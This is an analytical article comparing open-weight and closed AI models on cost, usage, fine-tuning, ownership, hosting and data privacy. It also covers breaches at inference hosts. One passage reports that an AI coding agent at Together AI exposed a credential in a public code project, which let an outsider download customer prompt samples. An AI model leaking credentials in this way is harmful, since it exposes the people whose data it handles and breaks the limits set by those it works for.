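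Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens for new input and $40 for output. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, puts cached input at $0.20, the same as Kimi's. The same job therefore costs $3.60 + $16 + $20 = $39.60, excluding Anthropic's separate charge for storing text in the cache.

| Model | Index score | Cost of the job | Saving compared with Fable 5.2 |
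|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 65 | $39.60 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 46 | $12.60 | 3.1 times cheaper |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | 32 | $1.31 | 30 times cheaper |

At these prices, Kimi can't be six times cheaper than Fable for the same number of tokens, because its new input and output tokens cost a quarter as much and its cached tokens cost the same. DeepSeek easily exceeds Prakash's lower figure, but scores about half as high as Fable.

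The calculation also assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens and finishes the task. A weaker model may need several attempts. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, it needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the average cost of a finished task is the cost of one attempt divided by *p*. This holds if the attempts are independent and someone notices every failure.

If Fable succeeds 90% of the time and Kimi 60%, a finished task costs $44 with Fable and $21 with Kimi, which is less than half as much. Kimi remains cheaper unless its success rate falls below about 32% of Fable's, or 29% in this case.

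The cost comparison changes if a person has to review each attempt, because the weaker model needs more reviews. At the success rates used above, the two models cost the same per finished task when a review costs $41.40, or about 25 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. If reviews take longer than that, Fable is cheaper. Open models therefore save the most money where a computer can check the result, for example by running tests on a program.

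The assumptions also tend to favor the cheaper model. Attempts are rarely independent, because a model that fails a task for lack of ability will probably keep failing it. Unnoticed failures can also cost far more than tokens. If each model makes only one attempt, Kimi's 60% success rate cancels out its price advantage once an unnoticed mistake costs more than $90.

### How much people use open models

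Prakash told SiliconANGLE that there had been "a 10,000-times increase" in the tokens open models process. He seems to have meant Together AI's own reported growth, from 30 billion tokens a month to over 400 trillion, because use across the industry had only tripled in a year. PYMNTS's *Together AI Raises $800 Million to Scale Cheaper Open-Source Models* attributes the industry figure to the company's press release.

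Fireworks' growth is much closer to the industry figure. It went from 15 trillion tokens a day to more than 40 trillion, or 2.7 times as many, in about a year. At the start of that period it was handling about 450 trillion a month, which would have made it 15,000 times the size of Together AI by Prakash's count. That is hard to believe of two competitors. If he meant 30 trillion, Together AI grew about 13-fold, which would still be very fast.

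The best outside evidence on open models' market share is Citi's figure of 65% on OpenRouter, which is probably higher than their share elsewhere. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks alone now handles twice as many tokens a day as OpenAI's service for developers did at the end of March. The dates differ and the comparison leaves out ChatGPT, but open models are clearly used a great deal.

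Open models have a much smaller share of spending than of tokens. If they had 65% of the tokens and cost a quarter as much per token as closed models, they would receive only about 32% of the spending. The real share is probably smaller. Fireworks has annual revenue of about $1 billion, while Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion.

Fireworks' figures also roughly indicate which open models people use. A billion dollars a year for 40 trillion tokens a day is about 7 cents per million tokens. In the worked example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs about 6 cents per million on average, and Kimi K3.1 Pro costs 61 cents. Large customers get discounts and their jobs differ, but most of this traffic probably goes to small, cheap models rather than the few that come close to the frontier.

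## What it means for a company to own and customize its model

A company can make up for some of a small model's weaknesses by training the model on the company's own data, and Prakash says the company then owns the result. In Together AI's Series A post of November 2023, he promised this ownership and the freedom to run the model on any platform. Early in 2024 he told Latent Space that customers' fine-tuned models were probably already the most used on his inference service. In July 2026 he told SiliconANGLE that such models become part of a company's intellectual property and that customers are "not sharing your data with a company that trains models".

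### From open weights to a company's own model

Suppose an online shop wants a model to answer refund requests. It picks an open-weight model that is cheap to run and whose license allows commercial use. It then collects a few thousand past requests with good replies and sets some aside for testing. During training, the model predicts each reply, and the software adjusts the weights to make the good reply more likely. The shop then tests the new model on the requests it set aside, downloads the weights and runs them where it likes.

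The post-training service that Together AI launched in October 2026 offers two other methods. In direct preference optimization, the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the highest-scoring attempts.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight because the software has to store the weight itself, its next adjustment and running averages of earlier adjustments. A model with 27 billion weights, such as Qwen3.8-27B, would need about 432 gigabytes, eight times the 54 gigabytes it needs just to run at 16 bits per weight.

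Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is cheaper because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Most of a language model's weights are in large tables of numbers called matrices. If *W* is one of these matrices, LoRA replaces it with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is a tall, narrow matrix and *A* is a short, wide one.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 32, *B* has 32 columns and *A* has 32 rows, so together they have 262,144 weights, 1.6% as many as *W*. Multiplying *B* by *A* gives a matrix of changes the same size as *W*, but those changes can only combine 32 basic patterns. This is often enough for a single task. At rank 64, Together AI's default for most models, the adapter is twice as big. Full fine-tuning can teach a model more new material, but it is also more likely to damage skills the model already had.

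The owner can merge the adapter into the original weights or keep it separate, which lets one copy of the base model serve several adapters. Either way, the owner needs a host that supports the combination of model and adapter. Together AI began offering LoRA training for Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, but customers could not yet run the resulting adapters on its dedicated machines.

### Why closed labs keep the weights

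A closed lab can train a model on a customer's data in the same way. OpenAI has let customers upload examples and use a private, fine-tuned version of some of its models through its service. OpenAI could give customers the adapter too, but an adapter doesn't work without the base model.

To make the customized model portable, the lab would have to hand over the base weights too. The customer could then run the model without paying the lab, a rival could host it for others, and anyone who got a copy could train away its safeguards. The lab therefore sells access to the fine-tuned model and keeps the weights. If the lab later retires the base model, the customer loses its customized version.

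### What the company owns

A company that owns a fine-tuned open model has exclusive control only over its own changes, the data behind them and the tests it uses to judge them. It has no exclusive rights to the base model, which competitors can also download. Trade-secret law is probably the best protection for the changes, data and tests, but it works only while the company keeps them private.

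A license can also limit what the company does with the base model. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licenses, which cover many open models, allow almost any use. Meta's license for Llama 3.3 is stricter. It requires separate permission for any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out, and it ends for any company that sues Meta claiming that the model infringes that company's intellectual property. Moonshot's 2025 license for Kimi K2 requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. Few companies are large enough to reach these thresholds, but a developer can set different terms for its next model.

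### How long the advantage lasts

Fine-tuning can make a small model better than a much stronger one at a narrow task. In April 2025 OpenPipe, which sold tools for this kind of training, used reinforcement learning to teach the open model Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions by searching an inbox of emails from the failed energy company Enron. OpenPipe reported that its model answered more questions correctly than OpenAI's o3, then one of the best closed models, and did so about five times as fast and for about a 64th of the cost. OpenPipe had a commercial interest in the result and designed the test itself, but many business tasks are just as narrow.

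Bloomberg had less success training its own model from scratch. In March 2023 it announced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights, after training it on text that was about half financial. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. Researchers from Queen's University and J.P. Morgan later compared the two models' scores on a set of conversational questions about financial reports. GPT-4 got 76% right and BloombergGPT got 43%, although OpenAI had not built GPT-4 for finance. Bloomberg's method cost far more than fine-tuning, but a fine-tuned model can also fall behind general-purpose models.

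In The Enterprise AI Show's *Own Your Weights or Rent Them?*, a speaker objects that a weight file is a "frozen snapshot" that loses its value within months or even days. That is too pessimistic for a task that stays the same. The shop's refund model will answer next year's requests as well as this year's if the shop's policies don't change, and nobody can alter the model without the shop's consent. The objection is stronger where better answers would earn more money, because competitors can then gain by switching to newer models.

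Prakash told Latent Space that he had expected customers to train a model once and then use it, but that they trained one version after another. A company using an adapter also has to train a new one when it moves to a better base model, because an adapter works only with the base it was trained on. The company can reuse its data and tests, which may be worth more in the long run than any one set of weights.

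### Four ways to run a model

How much control a company has depends on where it runs the model as well as on whether the weights are open.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can see the data | Who can withdraw or change the model | What leaving takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model through its developer | The developer and its cloud partners | The developer or a cloud partner | The developer | Adapting prompts to another model; any fine-tuning is lost |
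| Open model on a shared service | The host, and anyone who downloads them | The host, and any company it forwards requests to | The host, though other hosts can keep offering the model | Changing the address and key, then testing |
| Open model on dedicated machines | The host and the customer | The host | The customer picks the version, but the host can stop supporting it | Moving the weights and setting them up elsewhere |
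| Open model on the company's own hardware | The company | The company | The company, within the license | Selling or reusing the hardware |

On October 22, 2026, Together AI dropped Llama 3.3 70B from its shared service and recommended a newer Meta model. Customers who depended on the old model could still run it on dedicated machines or take the weights to another host, neither of which is possible when a closed lab retires a model.

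### Harnesses and the cost of switching

The "near-zero switching cost" that SiliconANGLE attributed to Prakash depends on the harness. The harness holds the prompts, the tools and the record of the work so far, and sends requests to whichever model the company chooses. On November 3, 2026, Together AI added support for Anthropic's Messages API and OpenAI's Responses API, which programs use to send requests to those companies' models. A developer can move a program built on either format to Together AI by changing the access key, the web address and the model's name. At launch, Together AI supported the two formats only for GLM models.

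Harnesses make it just as easy to switch between closed models. A company that has built its own harness can replace Claude with GPT-6. Open weights add a choice of hosts, so a customer can leave a supplier and keep the same model.

A harness can also lock users in if somebody else owns it. Brandon Richard, a guest host on The Enterprise AI Show, said he was becoming more attached to the prompts and tools in Anthropic's Claude Code than to the model behind them, because leaving would mean learning a new harness. Together Link partly solves this problem because its users can keep Claude Code.

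"Near-zero" is a fair description of the cost of redirecting requests, but a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, so the company has to test everything again. If it fine-tuned the old model, it also has to repeat the training. Prakash's claims about switching and ownership therefore conflict to some extent, because the more a company invests in customizing a model, the more it costs to replace, even though the company can still change hosts cheaply.

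### Who sees the data

Prakash promises that customers don't share data with a company that trains models. This addresses a common fear that a lab will learn from a customer's business and then compete with it. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised not to train on business customers' data by default. Together AI's customers don't have to rely on that promise, but they still have to trust Together AI with their data.

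Together AI disclosed on November 21, 2026 that prompts from June and July had leaked. According to Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, the company had collected samples of customers' prompts for use in software testing and stored them in a private repository. An AI coding agent then put a credential for that repository in one of the company's public code projects. Together AI's automatic scanner detected the mistake and the company reversed it, but an outsider had already used the credential to download the samples.

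The samples came from requests to MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, most of them made on four days. Faisal doesn't say how many prompts or customers were involved. The intruder searched the samples for credentials to other services and tested some of them. Five were decoys that the security company Dragos had planted, and Together AI was still investigating whether the intruder had found any real ones.

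Prakash apologized, and the company hired outside investigators. It also made new accounts default to zero data retention, which means the host does not routinely store prompts. Existing customers with sensitive data still need to check their settings. Other changes include credentials that expire sooner or give less access, and a check of every proposed code change for exposed credentials. Together AI says it understands that the samples have been deleted, but outsiders can't verify this.

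The leak contradicts Prakash's claim that customers have "complete control" over what happens to their data. SiliconANGLE published that claim on July 14, one of the four main days the samples came from. A closed lab could make the same mistake, so the leak is a reason to be careful with any host but is little evidence against open models in particular.

Dragos found a problem that affects Prakash's promise more directly. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how Dragos put decoy credentials and unique web links in about two million prompts and watched for anyone using them. One Chinese lab, which Dragos did not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that prompts sent to American hosts that resell the lab's models also reached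 the lab, so those customers were sharing data with a company that trains models, whether they knew it or not. Neither account reports that this happened at Together AI.

MiniMax, which makes open models, has given an innocent explanation for similar activity. It said its security software had automatically opened links from some forwarded requests, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). The company has switched off the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed.

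Dragos also found break-ins at three hosts, none of which had noticed. Some of the stolen requests carried the zero-retention setting, which can't stop an intruder who copies requests as they arrive. The marketplace OpenRouter said in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and taken 125 model listings off its zero-retention list, some only as a precaution.

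Fine-tuning means a breach of the host can expose even more, because the customer has to upload its training data. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that intruders took datasets and other AI-related data from Fireworks, a rival of Together AI. For a company whose main asset is the data behind its model, losing that data could be worse than losing a day's prompts.

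### The cost of full ownership

To keep its prompts off other people's servers, a company has to run the model on its own machines. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos' list is Nvidia's DGX Spark, at $6,950. Its 128 gigabytes of memory are enough for the 27-billion-weight Qwen model, but Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 11 times that much memory even at four bits per weight. Dragos says that for most teams, running their own models makes sense only for the most sensitive work.

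The staff who run a model usually cost more than the machine it runs on. They have to install new versions, keep the system secure and fix it when it fails at night. Suppose a company pays two engineers $200,000 each and spends $75,000 a year on a larger server, or $475,000 in total. Together AI would charge about $1.31 to run the agent job described earlier on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The company would need to run about 1,000 such jobs a day to break even, not counting electricity and assuming the server could handle them all.
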